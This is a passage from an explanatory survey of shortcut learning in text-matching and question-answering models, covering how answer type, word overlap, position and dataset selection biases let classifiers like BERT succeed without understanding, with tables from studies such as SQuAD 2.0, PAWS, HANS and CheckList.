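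Crowdworkers had to make these questions relevant to the passage, and the passage had to contain a plausible answer, meaning something of the type the question asks for. For example, one passage names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it. The unanswerable question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

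Rajpurkar and colleagues compared these questions with two kinds of unanswerable question that a program can generate. They trained and tested three models on each kind. The table gives the best F1 score, which counts declining to answer as correct when the question has no answer.

| How the unanswerable questions were made | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Pair a SQuAD question with another paragraph of the same article | 83.0 |
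| Swap a name, number or word in a SQuAD question | 89.6 |
| Have a person write one, with a plausible answer in the passage | 67.6 |

The questions paired with another paragraph are the most like WikiQA's non-matching pairs, since the text comes from the right article but may contain nothing of the right answer type. They were much easier than the human-written questions, which fits the idea that a model can reject many of them by answer type alone. But Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the other paragraph was often not very relevant, which would also make those questions easier. A missing answer type can't explain why the edited questions were the easiest of all, because they keep their original passage, which normally still contains something of the right type. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that the edits lacked variety, so a model may have learned to spot them.

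When a system wrongly answered one of the human-written questions, it gave exactly the plausible answer about half the time. People did too, so this alone isn't evidence of type matching.

The best of these models, which predate BERT, scored 66.3 on the test set, compared with 89.5 for people. By 2019, a BERT-based system had reached 83 using extra, automatically generated unanswerable questions, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021).

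SQuAD 2.0 has its own gap, however. If every passage is on topic and contains something of the right type, T and A are always 1, and a model can't learn to reject a passage that lacks the right type. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested a leading system trained on SQuAD 2.0 on text from a different domain, and its performance dropped considerably. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 failed even on the simpler unanswerable questions, where the passage contained nothing of the right type. The change of domain may explain part of this, but the result is what one would expect if the models had never needed to check for a missing type.

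### Five ways to build "not enough information"

A more direct test is to change only the non-matching examples and see what the model learns. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) tests this in fact verification, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. To create examples of the last label, "not enough information", a dataset's makers must find or invent evidence that doesn't settle the claim.

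Qiu and colleagues did so in five ways, using SciFact, a set of scientific claims written by experts:

- Placeholder: an empty field or a fixed marker in place of evidence.
- Random: a passage taken from an unrelated claim or document.
- Position: a passage from a predictable place in a document that doesn't settle the claim.
- Near miss: a passage that shares many words with the claim, found with BM25.
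- Cited: a passage from a document cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it.

They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each version of the data and tested each resulting model on all five versions. Each test set had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted ones and 61 with not enough information, and only the evidence for the last group differed between test sets. The table shows the F1 score for "not enough information", averaged over three random seeds.

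| Trained on | Placeholder | Random | Position | Near miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Position | 1.000 | 0.063 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.768 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The model trained on random passages was almost perfect on random passages but poor on related ones. It could do well in training by detecting that a passage was about a different subject. Random passages shared only 1.3 words with their claims on average, while a set of related passages that people had confirmed as insufficient shared 6.2.

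The near-miss and cited rows are closer to WikiQA and QQP, because the training evidence was always related to the claim. The two models scored only 0.68 and 0.60 on random passages, which should have been easy to reject. Training them to reject related passages evidently didn't make them reliable at rejecting unrelated ones. But they did no worse on random passages than on the kind they had trained on, so there is no sign that they favored unrelated evidence the way the toy model did. They were also weak classifiers in general. The cited model's average F1 over the three labels was below 0.48 on every test set.

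Related passages sometimes happen to contain enough evidence to settle a claim, so two people checked 250 of them and judged 223 insufficient. Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on 54 of the harder confirmed cases. The near-miss model classified 69% of them as insufficient, the cited model 68%, the random model 22% and the placeholder model none. Training DeBERTa on a mixture of all five kinds gave much better results, with an F1 of 0.90 on random passages and 0.80 on each of the two related kinds.

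Qiu and colleagues got partly different results when they also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion parameters, on sets of 831 examples that differed only in the evidence for "not enough information". Before fine-tuning, it averaged 0.79 on the near-miss and cited tests. Fine-tuning with placeholders reduced this to 0.05, removing an ability the model already had. However, when they trained it only on near-miss and cited passages, it averaged 0.92 on the three other kinds, including random passages. DeBERTa, trained on the same two kinds, scored 0.69 on random passages. A larger model may therefore cope better when its training data lacks unrelated examples.

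A test with 61 insufficient examples can't detect errors as rare as BERT's in the all-pairs test, so Qwen2.5 could still make them. The study shows that a model's ability to reject evidence depends on which kinds of insufficient evidence were in its training data. It isn't about answer type, since a claim has no expected answer, such as a person or a date.

### How often a question appears in QQP

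The choice of non-duplicates for QQP also left a cue unrelated to what the questions mean. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) predicted the labels from three counts: how many times each of the two questions appears in the dataset, and how many other questions are paired with both. From these counts alone, their classifier got 79.6% of the labels right on a test set where guessing gets 50%. A neural network given the text of the questions got 82.6%.

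A pair is usually a duplicate if both questions appear many times, but usually not if one appears often and the other rarely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from the "related questions" that Quora added, many of which may appear in only a few pairs. They couldn't confirm it because Quora didn't publish the details.

A model given only the text doesn't receive these counts, but it may learn them indirectly. Zhang and colleagues trained an older kind of neural network on QQP, then paired each training question with itself. Every pair matched, but the network tended to give lower scores to questions that had appeared only once. It had also been trained on those questions less often, so unfamiliarity could have contributed to the lower scores. The counts don't help in an all-pairs test, because every question appears in the same number of pairs.

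To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues weighted the training pairs. They estimated how likely each pair was to be a duplicate, given only its counts, and gave larger weights to pairs whose labels were unlikely under this estimate. In a simplified version where half of all pairs are duplicates, suppose a pair has a 90% chance of being a duplicate, given its counts. It gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if it is a duplicate, and 1/0.1, or 10, if it is not. The nine duplicates in every ten such pairs then have the same total weight as the one non-duplicate, so the counts no longer predict the label.

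When Zhang and colleagues applied the weights to the test set, the accuracy of the counts-only classifier fell from 79.6% to 54.4%. Training with the weights also helped the neural network. Its accuracy on questions paired with themselves rose from 89.5% to 92.6%, and on a separate set of paraphrases from 51.9% to 56.8%. (The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the pairs in that set have the same label.)

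Reweighting works only if the data contain some examples of every kind that matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method removes the bias if, for any combination of counts, a pair with either label had some chance of getting into the dataset. Even then, the weights can become extreme. The average weight was 1, but the largest was 4,953.

Mussmann and colleagues point out that reweighting can't make up for missing kinds of non-matching pairs. In the toy model, if training pair i has weight c_i, the gradient for b is the average of c_i · (p_i − y_i), and the gradient for w_T is the average of c_i · (p_i − y_i) · T_i. T_i is still 1 for every pair, so the two gradients are identical whatever the weights. If we chose weights that made answer type useless for predicting the label, w_A would stay at zero. But an unrelated pair would score 0.5, the same as every on-topic pair, because the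 model would still have no examples from which to learn that topic matters.

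## Does fine-tuning favour type matching over understanding?

WikiQA's training pairs allow a classifier to rely on answer type but don't require it. A classifier that understood every question and sentence would fit them at least as well, so the rule a model learns also depends on how training proceeds. The best evidence comes from reading comprehension, where models learned to use answer type before they learned to recognise paraphrases. They learned even earlier where in a passage the answer usually appears.

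### A system built on type and context

One reading comprehension question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives dates for two palaces and then for "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) point out in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* that a simple rule finds the answer: choose a phrase of the type the question asks for that is near the question's important words.

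They built two systems around this rule. The first gives every phrase of up to ten words a score:

score = type score + context score

For the type score, a small network compares the question's words that state the answer type ("when", or "year" in "what year") with the phrase and the five words on either side of it. The context score depends on how many of the question's words, or words with similar meanings, appear within 5, 10 and 20 words of the phrase. The system barely uses word order.

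The second system, FastQA, uses a recurrent network, which reads the passage one word at a time. Each passage word comes with two extra numbers that measure how well it matches the words of the question. FastQA leaves out the elaborate layer that rival systems used to compare every question word with every passage word.

The table shows results on SQuAD's development set. F1 here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

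| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Earlier baseline with hand-designed features | 51.0 |
| Type score plus context score | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network without the extra numbers | 58.2 |
| The same network, with a mark on each passage word that is in the question | 71.8 |
| FastQA | 76.3 |

On the official test set, FastQA scored 77.1, and the best rival at the end of 2016 scored 77.9. Marking the question's words in the passage added 13.6 points, so much of FastQA's success came from the context half of the rule, not just from matching the answer type.

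Weissenborn and colleagues then read some of FastQA's answers. The rule would have produced about 35 of the 55 wrong answers and about 44 of the 50 correct ones. In one of the errors, the question asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, and the passage also gave the date of the record high. They concluded that FastQA, and probably its rivals, had mostly learned the rule.

The 44 correct answers only weakly support that conclusion. If the rule can answer most SQuAD questions, its answers will match most correct answers, however the model found them. The errors are better evidence, but people's wrong answers are also often of the right type, as they were on SQuAD 2.0.

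### Returning the first entity that fits

A much cruder rule uses only the first word of the question. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, applied it with software that finds names, dates and places in text. The rule returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what".

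They compared this rule with BERT on five datasets. Natural Questions consists of Google searches paired with Wikipedia text, and the SQuAD questions came from SQuAD 2.0. The table also includes a rule that always returns the first person, and BERT's scores with only the question's first word or with no question. All scores are F1.

| Dataset | BERT, full question | First entity that fits | First person | BERT, first word only | BERT, no question |
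|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 35.9 | 24.1 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58.7 | 25.2 | 8.9 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| QuAC (dialogues) | 33.3 | 17.2 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 60.1 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

On Natural Questions, choosing the first entity whose type fits the question word scores almost half as high as BERT. Always returning a person scores 24.1, so matching the type to the question word adds about 12 points. BERT gained more from the question word, with its score rising from 32.7 when given no question to 50.3 when given only the first word.

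The SQuAD figure of 30.0 is harder to interpret, because returning the first person named, whatever the question, scored almost as well. SQuAD 2.0 also gives credit for declining to answer an unanswerable question, and Sen and Saffari attribute BERT's score of 49.5 without seeing the question mainly to this. If the entity rules returned nothing when they found no suitable entity, some of their score would also come from this credit.

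These rules show how well a system can do on each dataset using answer type alone, and BERT does far better on all five. BERT may still use type as part of a better method, such as choosing among several dates by the words around them.

Another of Sen and Saffari's tests suggests that BERT did not use some other parts of the question. They negated each test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The model trained on Natural Questions kept its original answers almost every time. Its F1 against the original answers was 68.9, compared with 73.5 before the change. A rule that uses only answer type and nearby words would also keep its answers when the question is negated.

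The SQuAD 2.0 model almost never repeated its original answer, but this may not reflect a better grasp of negation. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, so declining to answer every such question would usually have been right.

### The same question with and without a type shortcut

Lai and colleagues tested whether type shortcuts change what a model learns by varying how many of them the training data contained. They used two versions of each question, one that a model can answer from the answer type alone and one that it can't.

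Lai and colleagues began with SQuAD questions that start with "who", "when" or "where". They machine-translated each question into German, then Chinese, then back into English, which changed its wording. They discarded a question if more than a quarter of its content words still appeared in the sentence with the answer, so that matching words would be of little help.

The hard version keeps the whole passage. The shortcut version keeps the sentence with the answer but leaves out any others that contain something of the right type. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", that means leaving out any other sentence that contains a date.

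- In the hard version, the passage mentions that Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. A model has to connect graduating with receiving a degree.
- In the shortcut version, the sentence about 1501 is gone. The only date left is 1506.

This produced 6,306 training pairs and 766 test pairs. The researchers also made a similar dataset in which the shortcut was word overlap, and checked 20 pairs from each dataset. Among the answerable questions, 30 of the 36 hard questions required the paraphrase, and the shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut questions.

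Lai and colleagues first trained BERT on each version separately. It reached 90% F1 on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the hard version.

They then blocked some of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for each word. BERT needed 96 of these numbers to reach 91% on the shortcut questions and 384 on the hard ones. Lai and colleagues treat these counts as a measure of how many parameters each skill needs. But they left the rest of BERT intact, so the test more directly measures how much information the last layer has to pass on.

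The team then trained BERT and BiDAF, an older reading comprehension network, on mixtures with between 0% and 90% shortcut questions. BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions fell from 69% with no shortcut questions in training to 55% with 90%. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse on hard questions. Scores on shortcut questions changed little.

BiDAF answered the Luther question correctly after training only on hard questions. When more than 70% of the training questions had shortcuts, it used only the fact that "when" calls for a date and couldn't tell which of the two dates was correct.

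When 90% of the training questions were shortcut questions, BiDAF's score on shortcut test questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps, then stayed at about 85%. Its score on hard questions barely changed over the next 800 steps. When only 10% were shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores reached 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the score on hard questions passed 60%.

These results are less decisive than they look, because a shortcut question is easier for any reader when its passage contains fewer possible answers. Even a model that relied entirely on meaning would therefore show a gap between the two scores.

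The mixtures also had a fixed size, so more shortcut questions meant fewer hard ones. When 90% were shortcut questions, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions were hard. BiDAF may have lost 14 points because the shortcut questions taught it to match types, or because it had too few hard questions to learn from. Training it on only those 630 hard questions would help separate the two explanations. Either way, training on mostly type shortcuts produced a model that was worse at recognising paraphrases.

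### Position before type

Lai and colleagues compared type matching with a difficult skill. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared it with other shortcuts in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* and found that type matching wasn't the one models learned most readily.

They studied three shortcuts:

- Position: the answer is in the passage's first sentence.
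- Word matching: the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: the answer is the only thing of its type in the passage.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions from the original SQuAD and Natural Questions that could be answered using any of the three shortcuts, so the training data did not favour one over another. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked.

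Both models scored highest on questions where only the position shortcut worked, on both datasets and throughout training. Their scores on those questions rose sharply within the first few hundred steps. They also did better when word matching or type matching worked than when no shortcut did, which suggests that they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn, using a quantity called description length. They took training questions that only one of the shortcuts could answer and divided them into blocks. A model trained on the first blocks predicts the answers in the next one, then trains on that block too, and so on. The description length is the total

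L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer)

over all the questions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer before training on it. A model that learns quickly soon gives high probabilities, so its total is small. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits.

| Shortcut that works | BERT, SQuAD | RoBERTa, SQuAD | BERT, Natural Questions | RoBERTa, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
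| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The SQuAD sets had 1,400 questions each, so BERT's totals come to about 3.3 bits per question for position and 4.1 for type. Type matching was the hardest of the three to learn on SQuAD for both models. On Natural Questions, it was slightly easier than word matching, but the difference for BERT was within the variation between training runs. (The two datasets' totals aren't comparable with each other, because the Natural Questions sets were larger.)

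A WikiQA classifier like Mussmann and colleagues' can't use a sentence's position on the page, because it receives each sentence on its own. That leaves two of the three shortcuts, word matching and type matching, and these results don't show a consistent preference for either.

In a final experiment, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training questions that a shortcut couldn't answer. When the position shortcut failed on 70% of the training questions, BERT scored equally well on test questions where that shortcut worked and where it didn't. But at nearly every share they tried, BERT did better on test questions that type matching could answer than on those it couldn't. They conclude that changing the mix of training questions isn't enough to prevent type matching. However, as in Lai and colleagues' data, questions with only one possible answer of the right type are easier for any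 reader, so equal scores may be too strict a standard.

### Larger models and more pretraining

If a model relies on answer type, it should do worse when a passage contains several things of the right type. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) used this to measure reliance on type, and used similar tests for six other cues, such as the answer's position and length.

To test reliance on answer type, they split SQuAD's questions by how many entities of that type the passage contained, then compared how often a model's answers were exactly right in each group. To avoid counting chance differences, they repeatedly resampled each group and measured only the gap between the low end of the better group's range and the high end of the worse group's. They also calculated this gap for human annotators, since some questions are harder for everyone.

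Models with more pretraining generally relied less on the seven cues than BERT did. The average gap was 1.2 points smaller for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base. Answer type was an exception, since RoBERTa-base relied on it more than BERT did. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more pretraining may make models more likely to treat a question as a search for names.

They also tested two language models trained on many tasks, without further fine-tuning. Flan-T5, whose training included SQuAD, had an average gap close to that of humans. T0, which hadn't been trained on SQuAD, depended on the cues even more than the fine-tuned models did. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier.

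Models can also learn these cues from datasets other than SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa on TriviaQA and tested it on SQuAD, and it relied more heavily on every cue than a model trained on SQuAD did.

### Why the easy cue comes first

Cross-entropy training concentrates on examples that the model still gets wrong. This helps explain why a model learns an easy cue first and may then learn little else.

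A simplified version of Lai and colleagues' experiment, with invented numbers, has 1,000 "when" questions, each with one right and one wrong candidate answer. In 900 of them, the wrong candidate isn't a date, so answer type is enough to identify the right one. In the other 100, both candidates are dates. Let d be the right candidate's score minus the wrong one's. The squashing function turns d into p, the probability the model gives to the right candidate.

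Each question pushes d upwards with a strength of 1 − p. At first, p is 0.5 for every question, so the total push is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Raising the scores of dates is a simple change that helps with 900 of the questions at once. Recognising paraphrases would help with all 1,000, but it requires many coordinated changes to the network.

Suppose the model learns the type cue first, and p rises to 0.99 on the 900 questions. The total push that remains is

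900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.5 = 59

Nearly nine-tenths of the original push is gone, although the model can't yet recognise a paraphrase. If only 100 of the questions had a type shortcut, the push left over would be

100 × 0.01 + 900 × 0.5 = 451

or almost eight times as much. This matches the pattern in BiDAF's training, where the score on hard questions stalled when 90% of the questions had shortcuts and kept improving when only 10% did. Lai and colleagues give the same explanation, as a conjecture: too few unsolved questions remained to drive the model to learn anything more sophisticated.

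*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with points on a plane. When separating two classes required a curved boundary, a small neural network learned to use both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow margin, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

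Starvation slows learning but doesn't stop it. In the invented example, 50 of the remaining 59 units of push come from the hard questions, so the model might still learn the paraphrases with enough training. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can fail to do so.

They gave a linear classifier 1,000 training examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1 and 300 input numbers:

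- The first number is a shortcut. It is 10 times a value z, which equals y in 90% of the examples and −y in the rest.
- The second number is y itself, so it is always right.
- The other 298 numbers are random noise.

The classifier could have reached a loss near zero with the reliable number alone, but at first it learns the shortcut much faster. If all the weights begin at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to half the average of y times its input. This is 10 × 0.8 / 2 = 4 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the reliable number. The 0.8 is the 90% of examples where z agrees with y, minus the 10% where it doesn't. The shortcut's input is also 10 times larger, so its effect on the score initially grows 80 times as fast.

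With longer training, a second effect dominates. An example's margin is y times the classifier's score, so it is positive when the classifier is right. Increasing the margins always lowers cross-entropy, so the weights never stop growing. Earlier theory showed that their proportions approach those of the "max-margin" solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

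A preference for small weights favours the shortcut, because a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the reliable number. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, but the classifier can correct those errors by memorising the examples' random noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable number if the shortcut is large enough, its exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs.

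In the experiment, the classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples where the shortcut was wrong, it was right only about 30% of the time.

A model could similarly handle hard reading comprehension questions by memorising the few in its training set. Further training would then not teach it paraphrases, and its score on new hard questions would stay low.

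*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified account of training, that a neural network learns a strong and frequent shortcut faster than the intended feature early in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, reach a similar conclusion without that simplification by analysing a two-layer network as it actually trains.

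In their setting, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples. They prove that if λ is small enough, the network follows the shortcut almost everywhere, even with as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. The network's reliance on the shortcut first grows exponentially, and the examples the shortcut solves then suppress learning of the true rule.

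A larger λ gives the true rule a chance. For an idealised network with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the true rule grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ) / λ)

which is 0.40 when λ is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%. With a tenth as many counterexamples, the true rule takes more than four times as long to catch up. In their simulations with enough counterexamples, some neurons learned the true rule after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. The mixture of rules that Shinoda and colleagues found in BERT may have a similar origin.

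Some theory predicts that training can favour the intended feature over a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) agree that networks learn shortcuts early, but argue that the effect of longer training depends on how many examples are used in each step. In their model, using the whole training set at every step favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the intended feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, they also found that networks relied less on shortcuts when trained with smaller batches.

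BERT's developers fine-tune it in small batches, so this theory would predict a shift away from shortcuts. However, Li and colleagues assume squared-error loss rather than cross-entropy, and a network that already has separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature.

None of these theories closely describes BERT. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network and is usually short; Sen and Saffari, for example, went through the training data only twice. The results about which cue a model learns first are therefore more relevant than Puli and colleagues' result about very long training.

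The theories also assume that the shortcut is sometimes wrong in the training data. In Lai and colleagues' hard questions, type is never wrong, but it isn't enough to choose between two dates. For unrelated sentences, WikiQA has no counterexamples to the shortcut, as in the toy model.

### From choosing a phrase to accepting a pair

These experiments show that models readily learn to use answer type, but they can't show how often a model accepts an unrelated text. Except in SQuAD 2.0 and some of Sen and Saffari's other data, every question had an answer in its passage, and the model only had to find it.

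A model trained in this way doesn't learn whether a passage is relevant. It turns the scores of all the phrases in a passage into probabilities that add up to 1, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't change them. A date can get the highest probability because the other phrases are even worse answers. A pair classifier has no other phrases to compare with, so it must give an unrelated sentence a low score. A preference for dates over names in an on-topic passage doesn't determine whether it will.

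BERT's low error rate in the all-pairs test also rules out a simple transfer from one task to the other. If BERT accepted every WikiQA sentence that contained the right type of thing, it would make far more errors. Matching type can be at most one of several things that raise a sentence's score.

In the two WikiQA errors that Mussmann and colleagues printed, the sentence also shares a verb with the question. The rule that Weissenborn and colleagues described fits these errors better, because it combines answer type with nearby question words.

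## Do shared names, shared words and similar question forms cause the same errors?

Shared words and names also lead classifiers to accept pairs that don't match, but mainly when the two texts look alike. On test pairs built to look alike, BERT's error rate is often 30% or higher. In the all-pairs test, where few pairs look alike and the threshold was stricter, BERT wrongly accepted about one QQP pair in 30,000. But two texts can share a question form and answer type and have almost nothing else in common.

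### The same words in a different order

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found about 1,000 pairs of questions in QQP that were made of the same words, and in 80% of them the two questions meant the same thing. That leaves only about 200 pairs from which a model could learn that word order matters, as it does in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

They built the PAWS dataset to supply more of these pairs. Their program makes them in three steps:

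1. It tags each word of a sentence with its part of speech, or marks it as part of the name of a person, place or organisation.
2. It treats the tags as a row of slots and refills each slot with a word or name from the same sentence that has the same tag. New York can trade places with Florida but not with a verb.
3. It scores the resulting sentences with a language model and keeps the best new one, provided it is not much less probable than the original.

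Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable swap. People then corrected the grammar, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. The researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. One of these pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

PAWS-QQP, the part of the dataset made from Quora questions, has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. The table shows accuracy for three of the models tested.

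| Model | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | Trained on both, tested on PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and two-word phrases only | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent network | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

A model that accepted every PAWS-QQP pair would be right about 31% of the time, so BERT's accuracy of 33.5% is consistent with accepting nearly all of them. Its ranking of the pairs was only slightly better than random, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 35.1%, compared with about 31% for a random ranking.

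Adding about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to the training data raised that area to 83.1% and left BERT's accuracy on QQP unchanged at 90.5%. BERT could therefore learn to use word order, but training on QQP alone had rarely required it. The simplest model learned almost nothing from the new pairs because it hardly represents word order.

Training a model not to rely on overlap can also make it give identical sentences low scores. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a model trained without pairs of identical sentences, so they left some in the training set, about 8% of the total. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they used BERT on questions paired with themselves.

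A model that relies on word overlap should also miss paraphrases that use different words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes an effort to collect paraphrase pairs that share as few words as possible. These pairs test for missed matches, whereas PAWS mainly tests for false matches.

### False inferences from shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a similar test for natural language inference, called HANS. The MNLI count described earlier also comes from this paper, and it mostly supports answering "entailment" when all the hypothesis's words are in the premise. The 261 exceptions to this overlap rule are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could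 learn to answer "contradiction" for those and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

HANS tests three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before. For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being implausible.

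| Rule: the premise entails | Pair where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% |

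Guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. Where the rules gave the right answer, BERT was nearly always right. But when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT's accuracy was 0%.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they don't seem to have followed the overlap rule.

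McCoy and colleagues mostly blame BERT's failure on MNLI, because training on it does too little to make a model use the difference between subjects and objects. BERT can probably tell the two apart. They point to other work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects.

They then added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT did very well on new HANS pairs, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. But it didn't always generalize to templates left out of training. In one experiment, the training set included passive sentences that didn't entail their hypotheses but left out those that did. BERT then got 0% on the missing kind, perhaps because it had learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" for every passive premise.

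### Overlap in newer models

The PAWS and HANS results above are from 2019. HANS itself was still in use in 2025, when *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applied it to a classifier built on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. More recent models have faced a similar test, using different data. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared three texts at a time: a sentence a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor x that shares many of a's words but means something else. A model passes if

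d(a, p) < min( d(a, x), d(p, x) )

where d is the distance between two texts' vectors. The paraphrases must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A model that placed texts at random would pass about a third of the time.

The models included two recent bi-encoders built on large language models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Both were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually differs in a name. They did much worse on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation had changed. In an invented example, "a black dog beside a white cat" becomes "a white dog beside a black cat". PAWS contains the same kind of change, so the weakness persists in models newer than BERT, at least in those that compare vectors.

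This test doesn't show how well a recent cross-encoder would do, since a cross-encoder can compare the two texts word by word. It also measures only whether the paraphrase ranks first, so a bi-encoder could pass while still scoring the distractor high enough to count as a match.

Language models that write out their answers may benefit from overlap too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, when asked to reason before answering, tended to be less accurate on inference datasets where the two texts were less alike and the sentences were longer. The paper measured likeness by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Unless adjusted for length, edit distance tends to be higher for long sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of overlap from that of length.

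### Names in QQP

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests one ability at a time on many generated examples. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models with about 91% accuracy on QQP. The table shows how often the models failed four of the tests.

| Change to the questions | Correct result | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
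| Replace a name in one question | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Keep a question's first word and names, rewrite the rest | Not duplicates | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Replace the same name in both questions | Same decision as before | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Use "before" in one question and "after" in the other | Not duplicates | 98.0% | 34.4% |

In the first test, a pair might ask what India thinks of Donald Trump and what India thinks of John Green, which are not duplicates because they name different people. Changing the place has the same effect, as when one question asks how many people live in England and the other asks for the population of Turkey.

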